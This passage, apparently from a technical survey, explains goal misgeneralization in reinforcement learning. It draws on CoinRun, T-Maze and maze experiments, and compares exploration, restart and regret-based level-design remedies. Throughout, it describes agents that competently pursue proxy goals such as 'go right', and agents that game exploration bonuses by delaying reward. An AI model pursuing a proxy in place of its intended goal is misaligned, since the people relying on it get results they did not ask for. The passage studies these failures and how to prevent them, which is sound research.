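A shortcut in the policy and a proxy goal both depend on a correlation that fails at test time, but the correlation can arise in different ways. In the standard CoinRun experiment, the level generator created the correlation, so a player who moved at random would have encountered it too. In the T-Maze, a player who moves at random soon breaks the link between location and signal. Suau and colleagues draw the same contrast between their work and that of Langosco and colleagues.

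An unbalanced set of tasks can also produce a habit, even when the agent's path plays no part. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses a problem with two actions and two kinds of task. In one kind, the first action gives a reward of 0.6 and the second gives 0.4, and in the other kind the rewards are reversed. If 90% of tasks are of the first kind, always choosing the first action gives an average reward of 0.58, against 0.6 for an agent that looks at the task. The paper proves that REINFORCE learns to use the context if the mix is sufficiently balanced, while an imbalance biases the policy towards one action and makes it generalize poorly. The designers can fix this by rebalancing the tasks, but that would not help in the T-Maze, where the signals were already balanced.

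A proxy goal describes what an agent's behaviour achieves, and a shortcut describes what information the behaviour depends on. A CoinRun agent that uses everything on the screen to reach the right-hand wall has a proxy goal but no shortcut. A humanoid robot that falls over when it starts from an unfamiliar posture has a shortcut but no proxy goal, because it has lost its skill. An agent has both when the information its behaviour leaves out is what would tell it which outcome to bring about. After the ice pushes it onto the other route, the T-Maze agent walks competently to the wrong goal, which fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization.

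Suau and colleagues illustrate this overlap with an imaginary office robot that fetches coffee or makes copies. It normally takes a direct corridor to the coffee machine and enters the printer room only to make copies. One day it is sent for coffee but the corridor is blocked, so it goes through the printer room and comes back with a copy. An observer would say it had pursued the wrong goal, although its instruction was clear and it had followed such instructions correctly many times.

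The same thing could happen in the version of CoinRun with a side door. The agent might learn to steer towards coins during its early visits to the side room. Once it always takes the main path, it no longer needs to know the coin's position. If the network then stops responding to the coin, the agent will have switched from the intended goal to the proxy goal "go right". The work described here doesn't test this in CoinRun, but the T-Maze shows each step on a small scale.

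### Evidence from larger environments

Suau and colleagues designed their worlds to expose the problem, and they leave open how often it occurs in realistic settings. Their networks were small, and PPO updated them on 32 samples at a time. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on far larger batches and many thousands of levels. That variety should make it harder for an agent's location to stand in for something else, although other features still could.

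Background colour can become a shortcut because of the path an agent takes. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a cross-shaped world where the agent must reach the centre. Each of the four training versions has a different starting point and background colour. An agent that always takes the best path makes the same move whenever it sees a given colour, so colour predicts the right move perfectly. If it also visited the other arms of the cross, it would see every colour with every move. Over 100 seeds, PPO learned all four versions perfectly but failed when the background had a new colour. Agents that began each training episode with a period of pure exploration did much better.

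Weltevrede and colleagues also found that this change improved performance on new layouts in a four-room grid and in a maze seen from a first-person view. They call policy confounding complementary to their own argument, because their tests use situations that no training policy could reach, not just detours. An earlier version of the work, *Explore-Go* (2024), reported better generalization in some games from Procgen, the suite that includes CoinRun, but not in others. Correlations of this kind are therefore probably only one of several reasons why agents fail in new levels.

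Agents that control simulated robots can fail much more often when they start outside their usual path. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents with four families of algorithms to control four kinds of robot, then started each agent in the middle of successful runs by other agents. PPO agents controlling the humanoid robot failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests, but in 81.6% of tests where they took over from another PPO agent. For SAC, an off-policy algorithm that rewards randomness, the failure rate rose from 0.9% to 38.0%. With the four-legged Ant robot, PPO agents failed in only 3.5% of the handovers between them.

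Videos of the humanoid showed that each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in its own distinctive posture. Suau and colleagues regard this as a simple form of policy confounding, in which an agent memorizes what to do in its own postures. But Lan and colleagues tested the agents only after training, so their results cannot show whether the agents forgot how to handle other postures or never learned.

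Forgetting is a plausible part of the explanation, given the results of one of their remedies. They let SAC agents begin some training episodes from states in the agents' own earlier runs, chosen where the current agent expected a low return. On the humanoid, this reduced the failure rate when taking over from other SAC agents from 38.0% to 5.8%, with no additional interaction with the simulator. Choosing the old states at random reduced it to 19.7%. The agents' earlier runs therefore contained useful practice that their later behaviour no longer provided.

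Agents that plan can also learn a model that is accurate only near their usual behaviour. MuZero learns a model of its environment and searches through imagined moves before it acts. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the learned model with the real environment in two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The model's predictions became less accurate as the policy being evaluated differed more from the one that had gathered the data. MuZero's search favours actions to which its policy network already assigns high probability, which keeps it where the model is more accurate. This makes planning more reliable, but it also makes the agent less likely to discover that an unusual action is better than the model predicts. Suau cites the study as evidence of policy confounding, although it measures prediction errors and does not identify any feature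 that the model has wrongly relied on or ignored.

Training can also strengthen a bad habit when the same action is right in similar situations. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) reports that when language-model agents train by reinforcement learning, some bad actions that are already likely, such as repeating an action unnecessarily, become more consistent over time. The paper's explanation is that updates which favour a good action also raise the probability of similar bad ones, and that this effect can outweigh the correction the agent gets from the bad action's own results.

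## How exploration methods reach the missing situations

If an agent's habits keep experience that contradicts its proxy goal out of its training batches, its designers can make it explore more. Exploration methods differ mainly in how they decide when the agent leaves its usual path, which determines how far from the path it gets. Some make it leave at random, while others direct it towards places it knows little about.

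### Random deviations

Under ε-greedy exploration, the simplest rule, the agent takes its highest-rated action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks at random among all the actions. With four actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each of the three less favoured actions has a 2.5% chance at every step, or one in 40. A particular sequence of two such actions has a chance of one in 1,600, and a particular sequence of five about one in 100 million. This decline is consistent with the failure of 20% random actions in Suau and colleagues' Key2Door corridor.

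Many designers also reduce $\varepsilon$ during training. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, warn that an agent with $\varepsilon = 1/t$ at step $t$ may never learn about sufficiently rare events. Suppose a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent acts randomly at those steps with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, so about 29% of agents never act randomly while the door is open, however long they train.

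PPO's small bonus for randomness is an entropy bonus, which grows as the action probabilities become more even. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such bonuses as popular in training language models too. For a single choice between actions with fixed returns $q(s,a)$, the best policy under a bonus of weight $\tau$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{q(s,a')/\tau}}.$$

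With two actions and $\tau = 0.01$, an action worth 0.002 less than the other has a probability of 45%, while an action worth 0.49 less has a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-22}$. The bonus therefore keeps the agent trying actions of nearly equal value, which is useful when a proxy goal yields almost as much reward as the intended one. It does almost nothing to make the agent try a side door that looks bad only because the agent hasn't yet learned to pick up the coin behind it.

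The bonus also does little to speed recovery of a neglected action. Its gradient with respect to the logit $z$ is $-\tau z\,p(1-p)$, which contains the same factor $p(1-p)$ as the policy gradient. In the earlier example, where an action with a starting probability of 0.0001 needed 20,000 units to recover, a bonus with $\tau = 0.01$ would shorten the recovery time by only about 14%.

### A corridor with twenty forks

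Suppose the room that would expose a proxy goal lies at the end of a corridor with 20 forks. At each fork, one move leads on and the other puts the room out of reach for the rest of the episode, and the agent doesn't know which is which. An agent that picks either move with equal probability reaches the room with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or about one in a million. If an episode lasts 20 steps, the agent needs 21 million steps on average to reach the room, about a tenth of a 200-million-step CoinRun training run. With 30 forks and 30-step episodes, it needs 32 billion.

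A trained agent can do far worse than one that picks moves at random. If it prefers the wrong move at every fork and follows the ε-greedy rule with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it makes each correct move only 5% of the time and reaches the room about once in $10^{26}$ episodes.

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) analyse a similar puzzle in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*. A diver has to make a long series of correct moves to reach a chest, which is equally likely to hold treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. Each move towards the chest carries a tiny penalty. An agent that maximizes its expected reward never goes, because the chest is worth nothing on average and the penalties make the trip a net loss. An agent that values only the immediate information from its next move also stops early, because it has nothing left to learn at the first fork once it knows where each move leads.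 Solving the puzzle requires what they call deep exploration, in which the agent takes several uninformative steps to reach a place where it can learn something.

### Optimism and sampled beliefs

One way to do this is to assume the best about anything untested. In the corridor, an optimistic agent assumes the room holds treasure. A wrong guess at a fork uses up one episode. In the next one, the agent takes the other branch and moves on to the first fork it hasn't solved. It guesses right half the time, so it reaches the room after 11 episodes on average and 21 at most.

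The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule turns optimism into a formula. The agent picks the action with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is its current estimate of the return, $N(s,a)$ the number of times it has tried the action in that state, $t$ the total number of steps so far, and $c$ a constant. In the earlier bandit, a learner that adds this bonus to B's estimate with $c = 0.5$ tries B again at once after an early failure. Even after ten failures in a row, it comes back around the 1,000th step, and after 20 it comes back after about 15 million. The logarithm makes the bonus grow slowly while the learner stays away, so it never abandons an option permanently.

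Count bonuses instead give the agent an extra reward of $\beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ for each step, where $\beta$ sets the strength. The bonus falls to a tenth of its initial size after 100 tries and to a hundredth after 10,000. Because it is part of the reward, it also counts towards the value of earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.999, a bonus 20 steps away still adds 98% of its size to the value of the first fork. A count bonus can therefore produce deep exploration, whereas the simple UCB rule adds its bonus only to the current choice. But a count bonus does not grow while the agent avoids an action. In the bandit, a learner that adds $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ to its estimate of B after $n$ tries would permanently abandon B if its first three tries failed, which happens to 0.8% of learners when B's true success rate is 0.8.

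In posterior sampling, the Thompson sampling mentioned earlier, the agent draws a random hypothesis before each episode instead of assuming the best case. An agent that thinks treasure and bomb equally likely heads for the room in about half of its episodes, so it needs about 22 episodes on average. It has to keep the same hypothesis throughout the episode. If it drew a new one at every fork, it would have to draw "treasure" 20 times in a row, again a one-in-a-million chance. Osband and colleagues make the method practical by training value estimates on randomly perturbed copies of the agent's data, so that the estimates vary most where the agent has little data.

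### Prediction error and stored states

Counts are of little use when the agent almost never sees exactly the same screen twice. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduces a substitute, usually called RND. One neural network has fixed random weights. A second network trains on the agent's observations to predict the first one's output, and its error tends to be high on screens unlike those it has trained on. In a test with handwritten digits, the error on a type of digit fell as the network trained on more examples of it. According to *HAC Explore* (2021), the bonus is proportional to the squared error, and the method achieved state-of-the-art results in Montezuma's Revenge and similar Atari games. One objection is that a sufficiently powerful second network could learn to copy the first on every input, and the error would then no longer identify new screens.

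An agent can also avoid repeating the difficult part of a journey. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduces a method in which the agent returns directly to a promising state from an earlier run and explores from there, which is easy in a simulator that can restore saved states. In the corridor, an agent that always returns to the furthest fork it has reached and then makes one random move needs an average of two tries per fork, or 40 in all. The method's second phase trains a policy on the successful runs. On the Atari game Pitfall, the resulting policies averaged 59,494 points, more than the 45,643 scored by the best run they learned from. This training took an average of 8.2 billion game frames.

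| Method | Average number of attempts to reach the room |
|---|---|
| ε-greedy, preferring the wrong move at every fork | about $10^{26}$ |
| Coin flip at every fork | 1,048,576 |
| Return to the furthest fork, then one random move | 40 |
| Posterior sampling, one hypothesis per episode | about 22 |
| Optimism | 11 |

These figures assume that the agent recognizes every fork and learns from a single try which way each move leads. A neural network would need many more attempts than a few dozen, but it could be very inefficient and still need fewer than a million.

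The methods also differ in when they stop driving exploration. Optimism about reward and posterior sampling stop once the agent is sure that nothing unexplored could give it more reward, so an optimistic agent may never enter a side room that offers no extra reward. A count bonus or an RND bonus rewards the visit itself, which would lead the agent into the room at least a few times.

### Novelty and contradiction

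Exploration bonuses can miss situations that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, and can reward new situations that don't. If a program counts visits by the agent's position in the level, a level with the coin in the middle earns no special bonus, because the agent passes through the same positions as in any other level. New wallpaper would earn a bonus under RND but teach the agent nothing about coins. Osband and colleagues make the related point that bonuses based on approximate counts work well only if the model that determines which states are alike generalizes in a way that suits the task, and the model doesn't learn this from the task.

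In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this problem in CoinRun. They trained a PPO agent on the standard levels and let it hand control to an expert on levels with randomly placed coins. In one set of tests, the agent asked for help whenever its action probabilities showed unusual uncertainty. It rarely asked when it reached the misplaced coin. Most of its requests came at the far wall, after it had run past the coin. An agent that used the same signal to decide when to explore would start exploring in the wrong place.

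They then tried an anomaly detector, a network that scores how much an observation differs from those in training. When applied to the agent's internal representation of the screen, it did about as well as asking for help at random moments, and its requests had no detectable connection with the coin. It did worse on the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels.

To find out what a better rule could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained separate networks on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. A network given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A network given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, and seems to have learned to ask near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent's representation probably doesn't capture the coin at all.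 They tested only requests for help, but an exploration bonus calculated from the same representation would probably miss the coin too. RND could in principle detect it because it uses separate networks.

A bonus that brings the agent into the right room doesn't ensure that the agent does the right thing there. If the bonus depends only on the state, it may fade while the agent is still running past the coin to the far wall. The agent has then met the distinguishing situation several times without any experience that contradicts the proxy goal. A bonus that counts each action separately works better here because it also rewards untried actions inside the room.

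### When the bonus becomes a proxy

An agent that trains on the sum of the task reward and an exploration bonus learns to collect both. In CoinRun, with a discount factor of 0.999, delaying a 10-point coin by one step reduces its discounted value by 0.01. If looking around earns a bonus of more than 0.01 per step, the agent does better by delaying the coin for as long as the bonus stays that high. A bonus based on visit counts over the whole of training eventually fades in a fixed set of levels, but one based on counts within the current episode resets each time, so the incentive to delay remains.

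A novelty bonus can also reinforce the proxy goal it is supposed to expose. In CoinRun, running right continually brings new scenery into view, so the bonus would reward the agent for going right whether or not there is a coin. An agent trained this way could pass many levels with a high total reward and have even less reason to pay attention to the coin.

One solution is to train the agent that performs the task without the exploration bonus. Weltevrede and colleagues do this in Explore-Go, which begins each training episode with a pure exploration phase of random length. A separate agent can carry out this phase using any bonus. The main agent then takes over from the state the explorer reached and trains only on what happens next, with the ordinary reward.

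This can also increase the first weight in the policy gradient, the number of visits to a state. The agent in the earlier side-room calculation needed more than $10^{23}$ units because it learned to avoid the door. If the exploration phase ended inside the room in 1% of episodes, about 10,800 units would be enough. The main agent would still have to try the coin by itself, but avoiding the door would no longer keep it out of the room.

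### Whether exploration improves generalization

The clearest evidence that neglected states matter comes from a 5-by-5 grid. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) describes agents trained to reach one corner from a fixed starting corner, then tested from a different corner. The agents kept a separate estimate for each action in each cell, so the results cannot depend on how a neural network represents the grid. Both ε-greedy and UCB agents quickly learned the best route from the training start. Over 100 runs, the UCB agents also reliably found the best route from the new start, while the ε-greedy agents did much worse and varied more. The new start was reachable during training, so this test is like placing a CoinRun agent in the side room.

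Jiang and colleagues then built a version for neural networks, called Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE). Several copies of the network's output layers start from different random weights, and the agent favours actions on which they disagree. More data would reduce the uncertainty that comes from lack of experience, but exploration cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from chance or from not knowing which level the agent is in. To separate the two, each copy predicts a whole distribution of returns, so that the spread within a distribution doesn't count as disagreement.

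On the 16 Procgen games, EDE's median test score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on. Two methods that used total uncertainty, without separating the two kinds, did worse than plain DQN. A method that repeated random actions for several steps improved only slightly on QR-DQN. So the kind of exploration matters at least as much as the amount.

Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 200 layouts of a four-room grid and tested them on 200 others. Raising the weight of an exploration bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 made a DQN agent visit more of the training layouts, but its value estimates became no more accurate, and it generalized worse than an agent trained with Explore-Go. This is probably because an exploring agent often enters an unusual state and then takes another unusual action, so it never finds out what its normal policy would earn from there. It has to estimate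 that value from other poor estimates, and the resulting errors can create new false correlations. Explore-Go instead lets the normal policy continue from the unusual state. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not fully isolate this trade-off between broader exploration and accurate value estimates.

Results on harder games are less encouraging. In the 2024 version of the work, *Explore-Go*, a separate agent explored Procgen levels for up to 200 steps using RND. The main agent's test scores did not differ significantly from those of ordinary PPO in 11 of the 16 games, including CoinRun. They looked slightly worse in two games and better in three. In those last three, objects move even if the player hardly does, so the starting states vary without much skilled exploration. *Explore-Go* suggests that the separate agent may have explored poorly. Exploration is not the only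 thing that helps, since *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* cites work in which simple changes to architecture and scale often improved generalization on Procgen.

All these experiments measured scores, and a low score doesn't show whether an agent lost its skill or pursued a proxy. Standard Procgen tests also cannot reveal the CoinRun proxy, because the coin stays at the right-hand end of the level. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) measured goals more directly. Brown and Young trained over 100 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. They gave each object a single preference score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90% of held-out pairs. The agents therefore had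 fairly consistent preferences, although nothing in training required this. But Brown and Young varied the sequence of training goals, not exploration, so a separate experiment is needed to test how exploration affects such preferences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy for goal misgeneralization more directly by choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own.

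### Lost reward, noise and danger

Exploration takes time away from earning reward and from practising the task. In the Procgen experiments, the exploration phase averaged 100 steps per episode, and the main agent could not train on those steps. *Explore-Go* attributes its agents' slower learning in some games to this.

Random actions also change which policy is best. Suppose a 10-step ledge beside a pit leads to a 10-point coin, and a safe route to the coin takes 20 steps. Without noise, the ledge is slightly better, with a discounted reward of about 9.9 against 9.8 for the safe route. If random moves replace 20% of the agent's actions and one in four of these sends it into the pit, the agent survives the ledge only 60% of the time. The ledge's expected discounted reward falls to about 5.9, and an on-policy agent correctly learns to avoid it. If the room that would expose a proxy goal lay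 beyond such a ledge, adding noise could make the agent less likely to reach it.

An agent that falls in a video game can start a new episode, but a robot or a chemical plant may not get another try. Cohen and colleagues proved that this problem has no general solution for an agent that must eventually find the best behaviour. They consider agents whose expected future reward is guaranteed to approach the best still achievable, in every environment that a computer could simulate. If the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, any such agent is certain either to be destroyed or to be incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to cause its own destruction.

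In the proof, an agent has tried some course of action $n$ times. It cannot rule out an environment that matches everything it has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. To be guaranteed to do well in that environment too, the agent has to try again, and the same argument applies after every further try. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most about 0.004%.

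The theorem covers agents that treat every computable environment as possible and have no designer to reset them, so it isn't an argument against exploring in simulators. It implies that an agent in a dangerous environment must leave some false beliefs untested. AIXI, the ideal agent that can hold a dogmatic prior, may stop exploring, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

In one example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives nothing at first and may switch permanently to giving 1 at some unknown step. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries it again and would miss rewards that started at step 200.

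Some methods of making exploration safer also limit what the agent can learn about a proxy goal. For example, designers can allow only actions that probably lead to states similar to those already observed, but this excludes many of the situations in which the proxy and the intended goal would call for different actions. Exploring in a simulator avoids physical damage, and it can reveal the difference if the simulator contains those situations.

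Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from doing so. They proved that, under a condition on how far ahead the agent looks, Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. The mentor need not be an expert, and in a simple simulated environment with traps, Mentee outperformed both a weak mentor and agents that explore everything. But Mentee explores only where the mentor would go. A mentor who wanted the coin would show it what to do in the side room only if the mentor had some reason to open the door.

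## Choosing the training situations instead of leaving them to the agent

A mentor who never opens the side door can't show the agent what to do in the room behind it, but the designers can start some episodes there. By controlling where episodes start and which levels the agent plays, they can give it experience of such situations regardless of its policy. It is hard, however, to know which situations will contradict the proxy goal, or to find them automatically.

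### Starting where the agent would not go

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, analysed agents that can begin from a chosen spread of states, called a restart distribution. One of their examples is a corridor of 50 positions with a reward at the far end. Two of the three actions move the agent back and one moves it forward, so an agent that picks actions at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the reward. If episodes instead start at a random position in the corridor, about one episode in 150 starts next to the reward and reaches it on the first move. The agent can learn the last step first. From two positions away, it then only has to learn the move to a position where it already knows what to do, and so on back to the beginning.

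Restarting in a state increases the number of visits to it, and that number is one of the two weights in the policy gradient. Without restarts, visits can fall sharply during training, as they did in the earlier side-door calculation. Kakade and Langford give a similar example with two states. As the agent learned to stay in one state, the share of time it spent in the other fell from 20% to as little as one part in ten million, and the agent's reward stopped improving.

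How well a restart distribution $\mu$ covers the important states can be measured by the mismatch ratio,

$$\max_s \frac{d_{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)},$$

where $d_{\pi^*}(s)$ is the share of its time that the best policy spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted, and $\mu(s)$ is the probability that a training episode starts there. Suppose training has reached a point where no other policy offers an average advantage of more than $\varepsilon$ over the states visited in training. Kakade and Langford proved that the policy's average reward per step is then below the best possible by at most

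$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \frac{d_{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

For example, suppose the deployed agent will start in a side room, where the best policy divides its time evenly among 20 positions. If every training episode starts at the level entrance, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. If episodes start evenly across all 10,000 positions in the level, the ratio is 0.05/0.0001, or 500. If half of the episodes start evenly across those 20 positions, the ratio is 2.

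The best policy has to be measured from the starting point where the agent will be used. From the usual entrance, the best policy in this level takes the main path and never enters the room. Training can therefore have a low mismatch ratio for its own starting point and still teach the agent nothing about the room.

*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that the ratio never exceeds the number of states if episodes start evenly across all of them. Agarwal and colleagues point out that getting it much lower is harder because it requires knowing where the best policy goes. For a simple form of gradient ascent that adjusts the action probabilities directly, their bound on the number of iterations grows with the square of the ratio, so lowering the ratio from 500 to 2 cuts the bound by a factor of 62,500. Softmax policies have no such guarantee, and in the chain that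 Li and colleagues built, training could take exponentially long even with evenly spread starts.

Robotics offers recent evidence that restarts work in practice. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes OmniReset, which starts simulated robots at different stages of a task, such as reaching for an object, grasping it, or holding it near its goal. The robots learned long manipulation tasks without human demonstrations, a planned sequence of increasingly difficult tasks, or an exploration bonus. Even infrequent restarts can help. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested tasks with no natural end. Resetting the agent at random, with a probability of 0.001 per step, led to significantly better policies overall, partly because it moved agents out of poor states that they had not explored enough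 to escape.

These experiments measured skill and did not test for proxy goals. Restarting also does not change the other weight in the policy gradient, so an agent that almost always runs to the far wall will learn slowly even if it starts in the side room.

### Which levels can correct a proxy

A level generator works much like a restart distribution, because it sets the layout and the agent's position before the agent acts. The common approach, domain randomization, draws levels from a fixed distribution throughout training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied when this is enough to prevent goal misgeneralization.

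They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. Training on such a level cannot penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy perfectly. A level is distinguishing by an amount $C$ if some policy that is best for the proxy earns more than $C$ below the best possible return on the intended goal. The definition says "some" because policies that are equally good for the proxy can earn different returns on the intended goal. For example, a mouse whose proxy goal is to reach the corner of a maze might or might not pick up cheese on the way.

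An unusual level is not always distinguishing. If walls cut off the cheese, every policy earns zero, so the level provides no evidence even though the cheese is away from its usual corner. The version of CoinRun with a side door is distinguishing if the agent starts inside the room, but not if it starts at the entrance.

Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and every return lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere gets the best possible return in the other 99%, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best. If it earns 0.8 less than the best policy in each distinguishing level, its average return falls short of the best by 0.008 in training, and by 0.72 after training if 90% of the levels it meets then are distinguishing.

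Theorem 1 in their paper generalizes this. If the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is no larger than the shortfall that training allows, some policy meets the training standard while pursuing the proxy everywhere. This shows that misgeneralization is possible, but not that it is likely. A policy that pursues the intended goal also meets the standard, and which of the two the agent learns depends on the network, the algorithm and the agent's experience.

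### Training on the levels with the most regret

One remedy is to give more training to levels where the agent does much worse than it could. The regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected return. Under minimax regret, training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible. In practice, a second program, the adversary, keeps choosing levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. If a mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, the adversary selects mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse stops doing so.

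According to Theorem 2, this objective rules out goal misgeneralization if training comes close enough to achieving it. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level, so a single policy could play perfectly in every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels it meets later. The mouse that loses 0.8 when the cheese is moved is not within 0.01, however rarely the original generator moved the cheese. But a proxy goal can survive if pursuing it loses at most 0.01 in every level.

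The adversary doesn't have to be perfect either. If it can miss the highest regret by up to 0.05, the guarantee weakens from 0.01 to 0.06. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved the converse, that any policy within a given distance of the best for every mixture of levels must satisfy the minimax condition to the same accuracy.

Maximizing regret works better than choosing the levels with the lowest returns. An adversary that chose the lowest-return levels filled its collection with mazes in which the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. For most training mixtures in the cheese-in-the-corner task, about 80% of its levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of those from the ordinary generator. Agents trained with this adversary did badly even in the usual levels. Maximizing regret doesn't favor unsolvable levels, because no agent could do better in them and so their regret is zero.

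The theorem covers only levels that the designers' generator can produce. In the side-door version of CoinRun, an adversary that can change the walls but not the starting position might never give the agent a reason to learn about the room. The theorem also assumes that the reward is right in the unusual levels, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may be wrong there. An adversary could then make the problem worse by concentrating training on the levels where the reward is wrong.

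The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything relevant. Suppose treasure worth 1 lies behind one of two identical doors, and the agent can open only one. Guessing gives an average return of 0.5, and someone who knew the answer would get 1, so the agent's regret is 0.5 no matter how much it trains. A proxy that lowers the return by 0.3 in other levels then doesn't affect the worst case, so the adversary can maximize regret without ever training the agent in those levels. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that learning can stall in this way. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, keeps improving the agent in the remaining levels after the worst-case regret can't be reduced further.

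### Three mazes and a varying share of revealing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas with PPO agents in three maze tasks based on those of Langosco and colleagues. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and touching the dish ends the episode. In the third, the mouse uses keys to open chests. The usual levels have three keys and ten chests, while the distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests.

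They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on levels from the distinguishing generator. With domain randomization, the agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid pursuing the proxy in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. Agents trained with smaller shares still did well in the usual levels and pursued the proxy competently in the distinguishing ones, so they had not simply failed to learn.

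The thresholds amount to large numbers of levels. The settings imply that a 200-million-step run has about 6,100 training rounds of 256 levels, or some 1.6 million levels. With 1% distinguishing levels, an agent in the corner task would have seen roughly 16,000 of them and still learned the proxy. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

The threshold also depends on how prominent the proxy is in the agent's observations. In the dish task, the network received the cheese's position once and the dish's position six times, because the researchers wanted a clear case of misgeneralization. When it received each position only once, all the methods were fairly robust, even with few distinguishing levels. Adding copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more vulnerable but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

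The researchers tested two of these methods. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a collection of 4,096 levels. It regularly samples new levels from the ordinary generator, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates to train the agent on. ACCEL also makes random changes to levels in the collection, such as moving a wall or the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but could produce many variants of a distinguishing level already in the collection.

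In most cases, both methods increased the share of distinguishing levels in training and prevented misgeneralization where domain randomization did not. In the corner task, every regret-based method was robust when 1% of the generator's levels were distinguishing. When ACCEL could calculate regret from the true best return, it was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero. At the lowest of these shares, the generator would have produced only about 16 distinguishing levels in a 200-million-step run.

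If none of the generated levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, PLR has no such levels to replay more often. ACCEL still avoided the proxy in that case if its edits could move the cheese freely or swap the numbers of keys and chests. Designers don't have to know in advance which proxy the agent will learn, but they do have to let the program change the relevant feature.

Even agents that did well overall sometimes failed when the cheese was in particular positions. The regret-based methods also took about twice as long to run in the two cheese tasks, because they needed extra play to evaluate levels. Ordinary training got the same number of steps for updates but less total experience, so the comparison somewhat favours the regret-based methods.

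### Estimating regret without a success to compare

The agent's own return is easy to measure, but the best possible return in a level is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate it because their mazes were small. In the cheese tasks, a program found the shortest route. In the keys task, it checked 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and opening chests. Designers of complicated environments seldom have such a program.

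The researchers therefore also estimated regret without outside knowledge, as the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level minus the average return of its current policy there. If the mouse has reached the misplaced cheese in one of 50 attempts, with a return of 0.95, its average return is about 0.02 and the estimated regret is 0.93, so the adversary will keep choosing that level. But if all 50 attempts failed, the estimate is 0 − 0 = 0, the same as in a level where the mouse cannot reach the cheese.

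This kind of estimate can turn a rare success into a lot of training, but only after the success has happened. That probably explains the failure in the keys task. Chests are rare in its distinguishing levels, so the agent was unlikely to achieve a high return by chance. The estimates were misleading, the adversary did not favour the distinguishing levels, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. The researchers suggest that ACCEL was even more vulnerable than PLR to bad estimates because it had more freedom to modify levels.

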